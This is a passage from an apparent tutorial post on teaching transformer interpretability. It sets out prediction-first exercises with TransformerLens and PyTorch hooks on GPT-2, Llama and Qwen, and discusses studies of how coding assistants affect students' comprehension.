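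Success on the first task also added little to predictions of comprehension. Programming background and type of assistant explained about 40 percent of the variation in comprehension scores, and adding accuracy on the first task raised this only to 42 percent. ARENA's exercises come with tests that check whether a student's function behaves correctly. If the study's result carries over to these exercises, a student could pass every test and still understand little of the function.

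The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type that asked how the web page would behave if a given piece of code changed. These questions come closest to testing a mental model because they ask for a prediction. Each student got only three of them, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference. But a student who can't recall a function's name may still be able to predict what changing it will do.

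The experiments also differed in whether participants knew they would be tested. According to Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, Shen and Tamkin told participants about the quiz but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. Balepur and colleagues didn't mention the questions beforehand. Students who expect an exam and have a semester to prepare for it might use the same tools more carefully. Neither experiment involved transformers, so both are only indirectly relevant to TransformerLens or nnsight.

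A student using an agent with nnsight risks running code they can't yet judge. The agent may also rely on an outdated guide, such as Orchestra Research's. The following exercises ask students to commit to a prediction and give a reason for it before they run anything. An assistant can then help with syntax.

### Exercise 1: Load one model twice

The first exercise tests the belief that two models with the same predictions must have the same internal values. A TransformerLens tutorial describes the loading options as changes that "preserve the model's output but simplify its internals". That wording could also lead a student to expect identical logits, but the options don't preserve logits.

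```python
raw = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")
processed = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

logits_raw, cache_raw = raw.run_with_cache(
    prompt, prepend_bos=False)
logits_processed, cache_processed = processed.run_with_cache(
    prompt, prepend_bos=False)
```

Before comparing the results, students write down whether they expect the logits, the probabilities, the attention patterns and the residual streams to agree. They then test a more precise prediction about the residual stream:

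```python
name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"
a, b = cache_raw[name], cache_processed[name]

print((a - b).abs().max())
print((a - a.mean(-1, keepdim=True) - b).abs().max())
```

The first line shows how far apart the two streams are. The second should be close to zero, because processing removes only each vector's mean.

A student could get this far by remembering a list of which values change. A better test is to ask students to predict the difference between the two versions of `hook_z` at each of the ten tokens. For any given head, the difference should be the same vector at every token, even though the values themselves vary. To predict that, a student has to know that the library has moved a bias and that attention weights sum to one.

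### Exercise 2: Compare credit with removal

The second exercise tests the belief that a component's direct logit attribution can be used to predict what would happen without it. Students choose the last MLP in GPT-2 small, a head in block 11 and a head in block 0. For each, they calculate the attribution for " Paris" and predict whether setting the component's output to zero will lower the " Paris" logit by the same amount. They also list everything else in the model that could change as a result.

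For the last MLP, the list contains only the final LayerNorm. For the head in block 11, it also includes that block's MLP. For the head in block 0, it includes every later layer. A student who expects all three to match has mistaken a component's share of a sum for its causal effect. The mismatch is not necessarily largest for the earliest head, because the later responses can cancel one another.

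The GPT-2 without LayerNorm makes a good control. In that model, the last MLP's two numbers should agree up to rounding, but the numbers in the other two comparisons can still differ. Students who predict this can distinguish the effect of the final LayerNorm from the responses of later layers.

Students using this control have to include the final normalisation's learned scale in the credit themselves, because the loading code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* turns folding off. Before measuring anything, they should also compare the logits with those of the Hugging Face version, as the post does. If the library has restored an ordinary LayerNorm, the control won't test what they intend.

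### Exercise 3: Repeat a library result with PyTorch hooks

The third exercise tests the belief that a result from a library is a fact about the model alone. Students remove head 8 from GPT-2's first block with `run_with_hooks`, record the probabilities, and then try to get the same numbers from the Hugging Face model:

```python
def remove_head(module, inputs):
    z = inputs[0].clone()
    z[..., 512:576] = 0
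    return (z,)

output_matrix = hf_model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_proj
handle = output_matrix.register_forward_pre_hook(remove_head)
edited = hf_model(**tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")).logits
handle.remove()
```

As in the nnsight version of this edit, the student has to find head 8's 64 numbers just before the output matrix.

The exercise is most useful when the first attempt fails, because the student has to work out why. If a student compares this result with a HookedTransformer loaded in the usual way, the two models agree before the edit but not after it, because processing has moved the head's value bias to where the edit doesn't affect it. An extra token at the start of the prompt would cause a mismatch even before the edit. With the raw model from exercise 1 and the same ten tokens, the edited probabilities should agree up to rounding.

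Students can then try some of the older exercises on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, in which they identify which of a head's four matrices determine where it attends and which determine what it reads and writes. A student who has just separated one head from the joined code will see why the exercises deal with a single head at a time.

### Exercise 4: Move a GPT-2 exercise to another architecture

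The last exercise tests the belief that if code runs on a new model, it still measures the same thing. Students can start by predicting the two numbers that exercise 1 prints, then running it on Llama in full precision. The first number should now be close to zero, because HookedTransformer doesn't center the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm. The second shows the size of the mean that the student has wrongly removed. It may also be small, but it should be clearly larger than rounding error.

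Next, they remove head 8 by setting its value vectors to zero, the method in TransformerLens's older demo. In Llama 3.1 8B, each head has 128 numbers, so a student translating the code for plain PyTorch might write this inside a hook on the value projection:

```python
values[..., 1024:1152] = 0
```

The line runs without an error but changes nothing. Llama's query heads share values, so `values` has only 1,024 entries per token and the slice is empty. Because the predictions stay the same, the student may conclude that head 8 doesn't matter. HookedTransformer is more helpful here because indexing `hook_v[:, :, 8, :]` raises an error. The original slice does remove head 8 when applied to the input of Llama's output matrix, where all 32 heads have their own entries.

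For a larger change, students can take a notebook that plots an attention pattern for every block of GPT-2 and adapt it to Qwen3.5 4B. Before running it, they predict how many plots they will get. They will get eight, because 24 of the model's 32 blocks use linear attention. A student who predicts 32 has assumed that every layer that moves information between tokens uses softmax attention.

Students then need another way to test whether one of those 24 layers carries information from " Tower" to " of". They could run the prompt twice, replacing the layer's input at " Tower" in the second run with the input from another prompt, and compare the layer's outputs at " of". They should say in advance that a difference would mean the layer's output at " of" depends on its input at " Tower". To find out whether the prediction also depends on that output, they would need to patch the changed output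 into a normal run.
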